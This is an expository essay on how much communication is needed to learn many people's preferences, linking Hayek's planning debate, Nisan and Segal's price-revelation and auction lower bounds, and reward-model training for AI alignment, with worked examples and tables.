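# Limits on Learning the Preferences of Many People: Communication Complexity, Mechanism Design and AI Alignment

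## The question and how communication is measured

Communication complexity is the branch of computer science that studies how much information separate parties must exchange to compute something that depends on what each privately knows. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for collective decisions among people who hold private information and may prefer to hide it. Both are relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, when there are many people and they disagree. A developer who wants one system to serve a million users well has to learn something about what they want, and how much information the users must send is partly a mathematical question. The answer depends on what the system decides and on how the developer asks users what they want.

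Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, raised the question for whole economies. He wrote that if we had complete information about resources and preferences, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. But the data for that calculation "are never for the whole society 'given' to a single mind". They exist only in scattered, often contradictory pieces held by separate individuals.

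### From the planning debate to a theory of messages

Hayek joined a debate that was already twenty-five years old. Ludwig von Mises (1920) had argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that a socialist state could not perform economic calculation. If the community owns all the means of production, nobody buys or sells mines, machines or rivers, so they have no money prices. Without prices, a planner has no common unit for comparing damming a river for electricity with extending a coal mine.

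The best-known reply was Oskar Lange's *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) reproduces a later summary of it by the economist Robert Heilbroner. According to Heilbroner, the planning board does not need to collect all the information that Mises thought it needed. It can watch its warehouses, cut the price of whatever piles up and raise the price of whatever runs out. Abba Lerner developed similar ideas, and economists came to call the proposal market socialism.

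Hayek asked whether people's knowledge is used more fully when it goes to a central authority or when each person receives the little extra information he needs to fit his plans to everyone else's. He thought the second required far less communication, and used the market for tin to show why. If tin becomes scarce, its users economize because it costs more. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or a new industry has sprung up. A central board would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be the ones that matter to a decision.

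Two cautions apply when extending this to AI. First, most of Hayek's examples concern circumstances (an idle machine, a half-empty ship) rather than tastes, although he also wrote of ends whose relative importance only the individuals know. Second, the tin story is an illustration that makes it plausible that prices coordinate people with few messages, but leaves open whether another system could manage with as few. Roger Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, argued that the debate settled nothing because of this gap. Price theory could show that free markets allocate resources efficiently under some conditions, but this did not prove that a command economy could not do equally well. Boettke and colleagues, who write from the Austrian side, object that the comparison misses Mises's point, which concerned economies in constant change rather than the solving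 of a fixed set of equations. The dispute has revived as computers have improved, and now includes whether AI can gather what Hayek thought no board could.

Hayek had suggested comparing institutions as means of communication, and had accused mathematical economists of neglecting the matter. Leonid Hurwicz, a mathematical economist, took up the suggestion. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Hurwicz's 1960 definition of a mechanism has two parts. People communicate, either directly or through a central office, and a rule fixed in advance determines the outcome from whatever messages they have sent. Markets and ministries both fit this definition, so a theorist can compare them on equal terms. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) quotes Hurwicz on the two basic cases. In a command process, everyone reports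 everything to a planner. This requires a much larger language than a process in which prices adjust step by step, but it finishes after two exchanges, while price adjustment may take a long time.

Early work in this programme mostly measured how much communication was needed and set incentives aside, until Hurwicz introduced them in 1972. Setting incentives aside is convenient for proving lower bounds, because a limit on what honest people can communicate also holds when people might lie.

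### Protocols, rectangles and fooling sets

A protocol is a rule for who sends which message when, and which outcome follows. Each person's messages may depend on their private valuation (their numerical value for each possible outcome) and on everything sent before. A protocol is measured by the number of bits people send in the worst case, meaning the combination of valuations that makes the exchange longest. The communication complexity of a problem is the smallest such number among all protocols that solve it, including those nobody has invented yet. Proving a lower bound is much harder than proving an upper bound, because one protocol is enough to establish an upper bound, while a lower bound requires showing that no possible protocol can use fewer bits.

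Ilya Segal's *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (2006) uses an example small enough to work through by hand. One object must go to one of two people. Each values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3 and knows only his own valuation. The object should go to whoever values it more, and either may have it if they tie.

If both people announce their valuations, they send two bits each, four in all. Three bits are enough if person 1 announces a valuation and person 2, who then knows both, names the winner. An ascending auction, in which the two take turns to raise the price or stop, also needs three bits at worst, though it may end after one. The best of Segal's protocols uses only two bits. Person 1 reports "low" (0 or 1) or "high" (2 or 3), and person 2 then names the winner. If the report is "low", person 2 takes the object unless his own valuation is 0. If it is "high", he takes the object only if his valuation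 is 3. The object therefore always goes to someone with the highest valuation.

Could a better protocol use only one? The table gives the right winner for each of the sixteen preference profiles, where a profile is one valuation for each person.

| | Person 2 has 0 | Person 2 has 1 | Person 2 has 2 | Person 2 has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person 1 has 0** | either | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Person 1 has 1** | 1 | either | 2 | 2 |
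| **Person 1 has 2** | 1 | 1 | either | 2 |
| **Person 1 has 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 | either |

Suppose the profiles (1,1) and (3,3) produce the same messages. In the profile (1,3), person 1 has valuation 1 and person 2 has valuation 3. Person 1 opens as he would in (1,1). Person 2 hears the same message as in (3,3), so he gives the same answer as in (3,3), which is also the answer in (1,1). This continues at every step, so (1,3) produces the same messages too, and so does (3,1) by the same argument. In any protocol, the profiles that produce a given sequence of messages are all the combinations of some set of valuations for person 1 with some set for person 2. Computer scientists call such a set of profiles a rectangle, even when its rows and columns are not adjacent.

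The outcome depends only on the messages, so every profile in a rectangle gets the same outcome. But in (1,3) the object must go to person 2, and in (3,1) it must go to person 1, so (1,1) and (3,3) cannot share the same messages. The same argument applies to any two of the four profiles on the diagonal of the table, so these profiles need four different message sequences. One bit can distinguish only two, so every protocol needs at least two bits, which is the number the low-or-high protocol uses.

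A fooling set is a set of profiles, like this diagonal, no two of which can share a message sequence. If it has F members, every protocol for the problem uses at least log₂ F bits. Many lower bounds in this field come from finding a very large fooling set in a problem too big to draw.

The two-bit protocol is interactive, because person 2 must hear person 1's message before answering. A one-shot report, in which both people send their messages at the same time and a centre then picks the winner, needs more bits. With one bit each, each person can only sort his four valuations into two groups, and no choice of groups lets the centre pick a correct winner for all four combinations of messages. Three bits are enough if person 1 reports low or high and person 2 reports 0, 3 or something in between. The gap here is only one bit, but Dobzinski and colleagues prove that it is exponential in some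 larger problems.

Segal also treats valuations that can be any number between 0 and 1. The diagonal is then infinite, so no finite number of bits settles every case, and economists count the real numbers sent instead. One real number from person 1, followed by one bit from person 2, is enough. A finite number of bits is also enough if the centre allows a small error. For example, if it will accept a winner whose valuation is at most 0.01 below the other's, person 1 can round his number to the nearest hundredth, which takes seven bits.

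The worst case can also overstate how much communication to expect. If low valuations are very likely, the ascending auction nearly always stops after a single bit. A centre that starts with well-founded beliefs about people's preferences (a good prior) can therefore use fewer bits on average than the worst-case bound, though the bound still holds for the least favourable preferences.

These amounts of communication are all small when there is only one object. With L items, a valuation needs a number for each of the 2^L bundles, which is more than a billion numbers for thirty items. Reporting a full valuation is then impractical, so it is very important whether a shorter report can be enough.

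### Finding an outcome and verifying it

Ruling out every possible back-and-forth directly has proved very hard, so theorists often bound an easier task. In this task, an oracle knows everybody's valuations and wants to convince an outsider that a certain outcome is right. The oracle announces one message, and each person accepts or rejects it by looking only at his own valuation. If everybody accepts, the outsider must have proof that the outcome is right. In Segal's example, the oracle might announce, "Person 2 gets the object, and its price is 1." Person 2 accepts if he values the object at 1 or more, and person 1 accepts if he values it at 1 or less. If both accept, they have proved that person 2 should get the object without revealing their exact valuations.

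Any protocol that finds the outcome also provides a way to verify it. The oracle announces the entire exchange, and each person confirms their own messages. Verifying therefore never requires more communication than finding, so a lower bound on verification applies to every protocol that finds the outcome, however many rounds it has. The profiles at which everybody accepts a given message from the oracle also form a rectangle, so the fooling-set argument still applies, and verification in the example also takes two bits.

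The implication runs one way only. People may be able to check a proposed outcome cheaply and still have no cheap way of arriving at it. Segal calls verification protocols "patently unrealistic", and they earn their place as tools for proving what cannot be done. (The price in the oracle's message is no accident either: for efficiency and many other goals, Segal shows that any protocol must reveal supporting prices of some kind.)

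### How a developer collects preferences

Centralized preference learning means collecting preference data from many people and fitting one model or policy to it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see a prompt and two responses and pick the better one, so each label is a one-bit message.

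The developer then fits a reward model, a learned function r that scores any response to any prompt. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response z is

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an option that leads by one point is chosen 73 percent of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed labels most likely. Some versions multiply the difference in scores by a number, beta, which represents how reliably a person's choices reflect the size of their preferences. When beta is near zero, the person chooses each option about half the time, whatever the scores.

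In the last step, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The trained model, called the policy, assigns probabilities to responses. In the idealized solution, each response's new probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(w·r), where r is the response's score and w sets how much the score counts relative to the penalty.

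Suppose 60 percent of annotators always prefer blunt replies and 40 percent always prefer gentle ones. The fitted scores differ by about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. The gap would be the same if every annotator chose the blunt reply 60 percent of the time, so the scores can't be used to distinguish disagreement between annotators from inconsistency within each one. If w is 10 and the original model uses both styles equally often, the trained model gives blunt replies about 98 percent of the time. Halpern and colleagues say the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of a common truth. When annotators really do disagree, fitting the reward amounts to making a collective decision.

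This pipeline also differs from the economists' setting, where, in a protocol for dividing goods, everyone affected by the decision sends messages about it. In the pipeline, a small sample of people compares a small sample of responses, and the reward model has to generalize to unseen responses and prompts, and to people who were not asked.

### Three kinds of decision

An AI system may have to divide scarce things, such as hours of computing time, hospital appointments or places on a course. Economists call these private goods because what one person gets, another cannot have. The limits on allocating L such items can be severe, because a person's value for one item may depend on which others they receive. Dobzinski and colleagues cite the known result that, for unrestricted valuations, even a poor approximation to the highest possible welfare (the sum of everyone's values) takes communication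 exponential in L.

Setting a shared policy is a different problem, because one decision applies to all users. Examples are whether an assistant gives drug dosages to anyone who asks and how it handles a contested political question. Such a rule resembles a public good, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 economics award explains that there is often no good market solution for public goods. The limits here come from voting theory, and the question is how much welfare the chosen alternative might lose when there are m alternatives and each person sends only b bits. If m is small, people can report a number for each alternative, and communication is hardly an obstacle. But m can be very large, since thirty yes-or-no rules of conduct combine into more than a billion policies. Thirty numbers are still enough to describe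 a person's values if the values for the separate rules add up, but if the rules interact, the shared policy is as hard to report on as the bundles were.

Another, more ordinary case is answering each user separately. If v₁(y₁) is the first user's value for the answer he receives, and so on up to user N, welfare is the sum v₁(y₁) + … + v_N(y_N). When no user's answer restricts or affects another's, maximizing each term maximizes the sum. The problem then splits into N one-person problems, with no conflict between users to settle and so no aggregation. A user who can recognize the best of a thousand candidate answers needs ten bits to name it, whatever the other users want. The remaining work is looking through the candidates, working out one's own preferences, and whatever the developer does to guess well without asking.

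Some choices still require combining different people's preferences. If an answer helps one user defraud a neighbour, the neighbour's valuation depends on that answer too. Any limit that the developer places on all answers is a shared policy, and so is the default behaviour towards users who have expressed no wishes. But much of what people disagree about in a chatbot, such as tone, length and how much to hedge, can be settled separately for each user. A developer who fits a single reward to everyone treats these matters as shared policy, although no communication bound requires this.

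### One good outcome, or a record for all later decisions

The two-bit protocol gives the object to the right person, but the centre learns little about the valuations. After hearing "high", the centre does not know whether person 1's valuation is 2 or 3, so it might have to ask again if a third person later wanted the object too. Learning preferences well enough for all later decisions is a separate task from choosing one good outcome, and it can require far more communication.

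Dobzinski and colleagues give a case where the difference is measurable. They consider subadditive valuations, in which two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. A summary of such a valuation whose length grows only polynomially with L must in general misstate some values by a factor of about √L. But they also construct a one-shot protocol, with messages of polynomial length, that guarantees roughly 1/∛L of the best welfare. Its messages are designed for the allocation and need not describe the whole valuation. For L = 1,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, the protocol guarantees a tenth of the best welfare, compared with about a thirtieth using the summaries.

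Training a reward model is an attempt at the task that needs more communication, since the model has to score any response to any prompt. Anyone who knows preferences well enough to make every decision can also make any particular one, so a lower bound on the communication needed for a single decision also applies to the general record. Upper bounds for a single decision don't carry over in this way, so a protocol that picks one policy out of ten with little communication is no evidence that a developer can learn a good reward model with little communication. However, a good record can be used for many decisions, so the communication per decision may be small.

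### What "centralized" means

"Centralized" has three meanings here, and an arrangement can be centralized in one sense but not the others. Hayek used the word for a system directed by one authority rather than by many people planning separately. For Dobzinski and colleagues, the informational difference between a centralized system and a market is that the centralized system allows no interaction. Everyone reports once, and the planner must decide from those reports alone. The single reward signal that Halpern and colleagues describe is centralized in that it applies one standard of good behaviour to every user.

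| Arrangement | Who decides | Are data collected once? | Does one outcome apply to all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning board that adjusts prices to its stocks | The board sets prices, buyers choose | No | No |
| Referendum | The voters | Yes | Yes |
| Preference training on one batch of labels | The developer | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant that asks each user what he wants | The user, within the developer's limits | No | No |

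Each sense has its own limits. A lower bound that covers every protocol applies no matter who decides, so it applies to markets as well as ministries. Bounds on one-shot reports apply only when the centre asks once. They don't apply to a developer who collects comparisons, trains a model and then asks people about the new model's responses, even though the developer keeps all its authority. The losses from overriding disagreement arise only when one outcome applies to everyone.

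This also limits how far the communication argument supports Hayek's side of the planning debate. Dobzinski and colleagues read their theorems as support for Hayek, but they exclude market socialism in a footnote, because a planning board that keeps adjusting its prices can essentially simulate a free market and so has the same informational abilities. If markets are better than such a board, it must be for some reason other than the number of bits they communicate.

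## Why finding the best allocation reveals prices

Economists first proved a version of Hayek's claim about prices under simplifying assumptions. N people trade fixed total amounts of L divisible goods. Their preferences are convex, which means that if someone is indifferent between two bundles, he likes any mixture of them at least as much as either. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone faces the same price for each good, and supply equals demand when each person buys the bundle he likes best among those he can afford. The resulting allocation is Pareto efficient, meaning that no reallocation would make one person better off without making another worse off.

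Textbooks say that anyone who knows everybody's preferences can work out prices that support any efficient allocation. But *The Communication Requirements of Social Choice Rules and Supporting Budget Sets* (Segal, 2005) points out that someone who knows that much can impose the allocation directly. The textbook results therefore do not show whether people who know only their own preferences need prices.

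### The smallest message in a convex economy

Hurwicz, and Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter in a 1974 paper, asked how many real numbers an oracle must announce to verify that an allocation is efficient. According to Segal's survey, if everyone knows who owns what at the start, announcing a competitive equilibrium with N people and L goods takes N(L − 1) numbers. Of these, L − 1 are prices, because only the ratios between prices matter. The rest are quantities, L − 1 for each person except the last, since a person's budget determines his quantity of the final good and the last person gets whatever remains. With 100 people and 10 goods this comes to 900 numbers, whereas a complete description of even one person's preferences could take infinitely many.

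Mount and Reiter proved that no mechanism satisfying a continuity condition can reach efficient allocations by communicating fewer numbers than the competitive process. *The competitive allocation process is informationally efficient uniquely* (Jordan 1982) shows that the competitive process is the only mechanism with the smallest possible message space among those that reach efficient allocations, leave nobody worse off than with their initial goods, and satisfy certain regularity conditions.

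The requirement that nobody lose rules out giving everything to one person. That allocation is Pareto efficient, since any change would hurt that person, and finding it takes no communication. A theorem about how much communication efficiency requires therefore has to exclude it somehow.

The continuity condition rules out packing two real numbers into one. Alternating the digits of 0.123 and 0.456, for example, gives 0.142536. If this were allowed, the count of numbers in a message would not measure how much information it carries. But a tiny error in a packed number can greatly change the values it unpacks to. 0.19999999 unpacks to 0.1999 and 0.9999, while 0.20000000 unpacks to 0.2 and 0, so the second value falls from almost 1 to 0. Mount and Reiter excluded such packing by requiring that, near any profile of preferences, one can choose messages that change continuously as the preferences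 change. Unfortunately, this also excludes any protocol that announces who gets an indivisible object, because the announcement has to change abruptly at some point.

What the theorem proves also depends on how informational efficiency is defined. *On the informational size of message spaces* (Walker, 1977) compares several definitions and shows that Mount and Reiter's result holds under some, including the one Walker found most appealing, but fails under others. *Finite allocation mechanisms* (Hurwicz and Marschak, 2003) obtains counterparts for mechanisms with a finite number of messages, so the advantage of market prices over full reporting is not just an artefact of counting real numbers.

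Convexity is harder to do without. It fails when a good can't be usefully divided, like a hospital appointment, or when returns increase. An hour of computing time, for example, may be worthless without a second. When two people divide one perfectly divisible good and both have diminishing returns, a single price supports the best division. If one of them has increasing returns instead, finding the exact best division requires communicating infinitely many numbers. Xavier Calsamiglia proved this result, and *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) derives it again by a different method that needs neither convexity nor continuity.

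### Any correct protocol reveals supporting prices

Nisan and Segal consider a group of people who must choose one alternative from a set. The alternatives may be allocations of items or anything else. Person i has value vᵢ(k) for alternative k. Values are in a common unit such as money, and the aim is to maximize welfare.

Now give each person i a price list, with a price pᵢ(k) for every alternative. Different people may face different lists, and two items together may cost more or less than the sum of their separate prices. The lists support an outcome k* if two conditions hold:

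- **Buyers' condition:** nobody's net value, vᵢ(k) − pᵢ(k), is higher at another alternative than at k*.
- **Revenue condition:** the sum of everyone's prices is no higher at another alternative than at k*, so a seller who collected the prices would be content with k* too.

Prices like these prove that k* is best. The buyers' condition implies that moving from k* to another alternative cannot raise anyone's value by more than it raises his price. The revenue condition implies that the move cannot raise the total price, so it cannot raise welfare either.

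Proposition 1 is the converse, which is more surprising. Any protocol that always finds a welfare-maximizing outcome also reveals prices that support it, even if nobody mentions a price. The proof shows how to calculate these prices.

Suppose people follow the protocol and it ends with outcome k*. For each person, take the set of all valuations that would have led him to send the messages he sent. These sets form a rectangle, so every combination of one valuation from each set would have led to the same messages and the same outcome. Since the protocol never makes a mistake, k* must be the best outcome for every such combination.

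Now set each price by the rule

pᵢ(k) = the largest possible value of vᵢ(k) − vᵢ(k*), given person i's messages.

This is the most that person i could gain by moving from k* to k, given what a listener has heard. If there is no largest value, the price is the smallest number that the gain never exceeds. The price of k* is 0. The buyers' condition holds because, by definition, no person's gain from moving to k can exceed their price for k.

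The revenue condition follows from adding up the prices of k. Each price is the largest gain for one person, taken separately from the others. Because every combination of the remaining valuations is possible, everyone's gain can be at its largest, or arbitrarily close to it, at the same time. If the largest gains added up to more than 0, k would beat k* in some possible case, and the protocol would have made a mistake. So the prices of k add up to at most 0, the sum of the prices of k*, which completes the proof.

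The two-bit protocol for allocating one object illustrates this calculation. If person 1 says "high", he values the object at 2 or 3. If person 2 then lets him have it, person 2 values it at 0, 1 or 2. Person 2 would therefore gain at most 2 by having the object instead, and person 1 would lose at least 2 by giving it up. Their messages have revealed a price of 2, at which person 1 is willing to buy the object and person 2 is willing to go without it.

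Prices are unavoidable here because the information is scattered among many people. Segal notes that a computer with all the data can solve many optimization problems without working out prices. When each person holds only part of the data, however, they cannot find the best allocation without revealing supporting prices. Since the oracle can always use these prices as its proof, verifying the best outcome takes exactly as much communication as announcing supporting prices from the smallest collection that covers every case.

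### How long the price list has to be

Proposition 1 would be encouraging if a few numbers were always enough to specify the prices. To find out how many are necessary, Nisan and Segal look at profiles in which every alternative gives the same welfare. Any choice is then correct, but the prices have no room to vary.

Suppose that all alternatives tie and some price lists support k*. By the buyers' condition, nobody's net value is higher at another alternative k than at k*. By the revenue condition, the total price is no higher at k than at k*. Total welfare is the same at both, so the sum of net values at k is at least as large as at k*. Since nobody's net value is higher at k, each person's net value must be the same at k and k*. Each person's prices therefore equal their values up to a constant, which disappears once everyone's value for receiving nothing is set to 0.

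Anyone who knows the supporting prices in a tie thus knows everybody's valuation. Two different tied profiles cannot have the same supporting prices, so by Proposition 1 they cannot produce the same messages. The tied profiles therefore form a fooling set, which gives Proposition 2. If there are N tied profiles, a protocol needs at least log₂ N bits. If there are infinitely many, it needs at least as many real numbers as it takes to specify one of them. The diagonal in the one-object table was such a set of ties.

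With several items, there are many ties. Suppose person 1 values item a at 1, item b at 2 and the pair at 5, and person 2 values each bundle at what person 1 would lose by giving it up from the pair. Without a, person 1 has only b and loses 3. Without b, he has only a and loses 4. Person 2 therefore values a at 3, b at 4 and the pair at 5. Nisan and Segal call this the dual valuation. However the two divide the items, person 2 gains what person 1 gives up, so the total value is always 5.

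Now suppose person 1's value for a rises from 1 to 1.5. If person 2 has the dual of this new valuation, which is 3 for a, 3.5 for b and 5 for the pair, there is another tie at 5. If a protocol used the same messages for the old tie and the new one, it would also use them when one person has their old valuation and the other has their new one.

| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Old 1, old 2 | New 1, old 2 | Old 1, new 2 |
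|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | a and b | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| a | b | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1.5 + 4 = **5.5** | 1 + 3.5 = **4.5** |
| b | a | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| a and b | nothing | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

Giving a to person 1 and b to person 2 is the only right answer when the new person 1 is paired with the old person 2, and the only wrong answer when the old person 1 is paired with the new person 2. No single outcome is right in both cases, so the protocol must use different messages for the two ties. The same argument works if the value rises only from 1 to 1.001. For the protocol to be right every time, its messages must determine all three of person 1's numbers exactly.

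The example also shows why ordinary prices, one per item, are not enough. Suppose person 1 gets both items. Person 2 will be content with nothing only if a costs at least 3 and b at least 4, but then the pair costs at least 7, and person 1 will not pay more than 5 for it. Per-item prices fail for similar reasons in the other three allocations. The prices that work are 1, 2 and 5 for person 1 and 3, 4 and 5 for person 2, which are their valuations.

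The construction works for any number of items if each person cares only about his own bundle and never minds getting more. Every valuation then has a dual, and when person 1 has the valuation and person 2 has its dual, all allocations tie in total value. There are as many of these ties as there are valuations for person 1, and with L items a valuation has 2^L − 1 numbers, one for every bundle except the empty one. Any protocol that always finds the best allocation therefore needs at least 2^L − 1 real numbers (Proposition 5). For 30 items, that is over a billion numbers, which would take a person 34 years to report at one per second.

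For two people, no method requires communicating fewer numbers than the crude one, in which one person reports his whole valuation of 2^L − 1 numbers and the other picks the best allocation. The same lower bound holds for larger groups, since the others might want nothing. With N people, (N − 1)(2^L − 1) numbers are enough, because everyone but the last can report in full. Nisan and Segal left open the exact number needed for three or more people.

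### Honest people, and every protocol

The theorem assumes that everyone follows the instructions faithfully, so the communication burden comes entirely from each person knowing only his own valuation. Prices are necessary here even among people who need no incentives, although economists often explain prices as a way of giving people the right incentives.

The bound covers every protocol, so it applies to an auction or a group of bargaining software agents as much as to a planning board, and a developer cannot avoid it by asking users more rounds of questions. Hayek was right that finding the best allocation requires prices, in the sense that any successful method produces them. He also thought that prices were short, which is true for divisible goods and convex preferences. But for bundles of indivisible items, the price list can be as long as the valuation it summarizes, and any successful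 method, including a market, has to find that list.

Nisan and Segal write that any efficient mechanism is "essentially" a price mechanism. An efficient protocol does reveal prices by the end, but it doesn't have to work by quoting prices and asking people what they would buy. Segal's survey reports a later result of theirs about protocols that do work this way. In some allocation problems, these protocols need a number of questions exponential in L, while a different kind of protocol finds the best allocation with a number of bits proportional to L.

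The theorem was aimed at combinatorial auctions, in which bidders can bid on packages of items such as radio spectrum licences. Many designs run in rounds and have bidders report on only a few packages at a time, in the hope of finding the best allocation without collecting every bidder's full valuation. By Proposition 5, no design can guarantee the best allocation for all possible valuations with a reasonable amount of communication. Nisan and Segal compare this result to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which led researchers to study how particular institutions perform on restricted kinds of preferences, and they want auction designers to state the preferences for which a design works. That seems a fair reading, since the bound applies to finding the exact optimum when any valuation is possible. A centre that accepts a near-best allocation, or knows in advance what form valuations take, can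 sometimes manage with far less communication.

### From prices to budget sets

The argument so far has relied on a common unit of value. Segal removes this requirement by replacing prices with budget sets. A budget set is the collection of alternatives available to one person. Prices and an amount of money to spend define one, and so does a list of the schools that would admit a particular pupil. The oracle proposes an outcome x and a budget set for each person, and a person accepts if their set contains nothing they like better than x.

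The goal can now be any social choice rule, which specifies the acceptable alternatives for each profile of preferences. Segal asks which rules force every protocol to reveal budget sets that support the outcome. His proof resembles the one for prices. Once the messages have led to an alternative x, each person's budget set contains all the alternatives that he ranks no higher than x under every preference he might still have. These sets support x if x is acceptable whenever nobody prefers anything in his own set to x. Segal calls a rule intersection-monotonic if sets built this way always support x, and proves that these are exactly the rules that force every protocol to reveal supporting budget sets.

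The goals that budget sets can verify include Pareto efficiency (in the sense that no alternative is better for everybody), approximate efficiency, envy-free division, in which nobody would rather have another person's share, and stable matching, in which no worker and firm would both prefer each other to what they have. Budget sets cannot verify some other goals, such as an equal split of the gains. Suppose the person who values an object most must receive it and pay half his value to the other person, so that both gain equally. If his value rises, he is still happy with any budget set that satisfied him before, but he ought to pay more. Budget sets can only establish that a person likes an outcome at least as much as the alternatives on offer, and an equal split depends on how much he likes it.

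Revealing budget sets sometimes takes little communication. Suppose 100 firms are hiring from 1,000 workers, and each firm has preferences over whole teams. A full ranking of all possible teams would be far too long to communicate. But an oracle can verify a stable matching by stating who works where and which firms are open to each worker, which takes about 107,000 bits. Deferred acceptance, a procedure of offers and rejections, can find a stable matching with at most about five million bits, as long as no firm drops a worker it wanted merely because another worker has become unavailable.

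### Verifying a shared policy

Suppose a group must choose one shared policy from m alternatives to maximize welfare, and valuations can take any form. Segal shows that finding the best policy and verifying it each require communicating (N − 1)(m − 1) real numbers. Ties again explain this number. For any values the first N − 1 people have, with one policy fixed at 0 for each of them, some valuation for the last person makes the totals for all policies equal. In the obvious protocol, everyone but the last person reports their values and the last person picks the best policy, which reaches this bound.

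A proof that a policy is best is therefore as long as nearly complete reports from nearly everybody. With a million users and ten policies, each user must report nine numbers, which is manageable. With the billion policies that thirty interacting yes-or-no rules create, each must report a billion numbers. The number of users matters much less than the number of policies, because the work per person does not grow with N. Asking users only which policies they approve of changes little. Segal's survey shows that when N is large, finding the policy with the most approvals takes close to the N × m bits needed for everyone to report every approval.

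Weaker goals can take far less communication to verify. For example, a developer with a policy already in force might want a replacement that leaves nobody worse off and has no rival that everyone prefers. To support a candidate, the oracle need only name, for each rival, one person who does not prefer that rival to the candidate. Segal calculates that in the worst case this takes (m − 2)·log₂ N + log₂(N + m − 1) bits, or about 180 bits for a million users and ten policies. However, a policy can pass this test even when almost everyone would rather have another one.

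Even a short proof may be hard to find. Segal gives the example of two managers who must agree on a pair of workers. Suppose there are 3,000 workers, of whom 2,000 form 1,000 pairs that each share a language, while the other 1,000 each speak a language no one else does. The first manager knows who speaks what and wants two people who share a language. The second has a private list of 2,001 workers and wants both to come from it. The list leaves out only 999 people, so at least one of the 1,000 pairs must be entirely on it. Naming such a pair takes only 24 bits, and each manager can then check it alone. But the communication needed to find one grows in proportion to the number of workers.

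Conversely, a centre can sometimes choose well without being able to prove it. Segal's survey describes a public project that each person independently values at either 1 or 0. Suppose there are a million people, each has a 60 percent chance of valuing the project at 1, and it costs just under 500,000. The centre can approve the project without asking anybody and will almost certainly be right, because about 600,000 people will want it. To prove this with supporting prices, it would have to identify 500,000 people willing to pay 1 each, and even a protocol that succeeded only half the time would need roughly 368,000 bits. The centre's near-certainty depends on the 60 percent being correct and on people's values being independent. If it is wrong about either, it may approve a project that most people do not want, and it cannot detect the mistake without asking people.

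## What approximation and known structure save

The billion-number bound applies when the centre must find the best allocation and knows nothing about the form of people's valuations. Relaxing each condition in turn, Nisan and Segal find that accepting a good allocation instead of the best one saves little communication if valuations can take any form. Knowing the form can reduce the communication needed for thirty items from a billion numbers to thirty. Nisan and Segal's lower bounds cover every protocol, with any number of rounds.

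### Settling for less than the best

Selling all the items as one bundle to the highest bidder takes one number from each of N people and guarantees at least 1/N of the best possible welfare. Each person's share of the best allocation is worth no more to him than the whole bundle is worth to the winner, so the N shares together are worth at most N times the bundle's value to the winner. *Settling the Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Two Subadditive Buyers* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) points out that with two people, giving everything to the winner of a coin toss requires no bids and achieves at least half the best welfare on average.

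Any protocol that guarantees more than half the best welfare for two people needs at least C(L, L/2) bits, where C(L, L/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the L items (Nisan and Segal, Proposition 6). For 30 items this is about 155 million bits, or more than two months of non-stop typing at 200 keystrokes a minute. For 40 items, Nisan and Segal put the typing time at 164 years.

The proof uses valuations in which bundles of fewer than half the items are worth 0, bundles of more than half are worth 1, and each bundle of exactly half may be worth either. With four items there are six pairs, so person 1 has 2⁶ = 64 possible valuations. Person 2 has the dual valuation, which here means he values a pair at 1 exactly when person 1 values the other pair at 0. Every allocation then has a total value of 1.

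If two of these ties produce the same messages, then, as before, so do the two mixed profiles that pair person 1 from one tie with person 2 from the other. Any allocation's totals in the two mixed profiles add up to 2. Since the two valuations differ on some pair of items, one mixed profile has an allocation worth 2, and only allocations worth 2 achieve more than half the best total there. But any such allocation is worth 0 in the other mixed profile, where giving one person everything would achieve 1. No single outcome achieves more than half the best total in both, so all 64 ties need different messages, which takes six bits. With 30 items there are 155 million bundles of half the items, and by the same argument the messages need one bit for each bundle.

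For N people, Proposition 7 says that guaranteeing more than 1/N of the best welfare takes at least

(ln 2 / N²) × e^(L / 2N²) bits.

With 10 people and 1,000 items, this comes to one bit, which is no restriction. With 10 people and 10,000 items, it comes to about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ bits.

The ratio of L to N² matters because of how Nisan and Segal construct the hard cases. They randomly divide the L items among the N people many times, so that every share in one division overlaps every share in every other division. Each person has a private list of divisions and values a bundle at 1 if it contains his share in some division on his list. If one division is on everybody's list, a welfare of N is possible. If no division is on two lists, the best welfare is 1, because any two people would need overlapping shares. The communication needed to tell these cases apart grows with the number of divisions.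 But two random shares have only L/N² items in common on average, so unless L is much larger than N², very few divisions can meet the overlap condition.

For a million users, the formula therefore gives no useful bound unless there are more than about 55 trillion items. Large populations still face the limit, because most of their members might want nothing. A protocol for a million people has to work even when only ten of them want anything, and with 10,000 items it needs 3.6 × 10¹⁹ bits to guarantee more than a tenth. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions in Graphs* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2026) gives the general limit. With polynomial communication, meaning an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of N and L, the best possible guarantee is the larger of 1/N and a quantity of order 1/√L.

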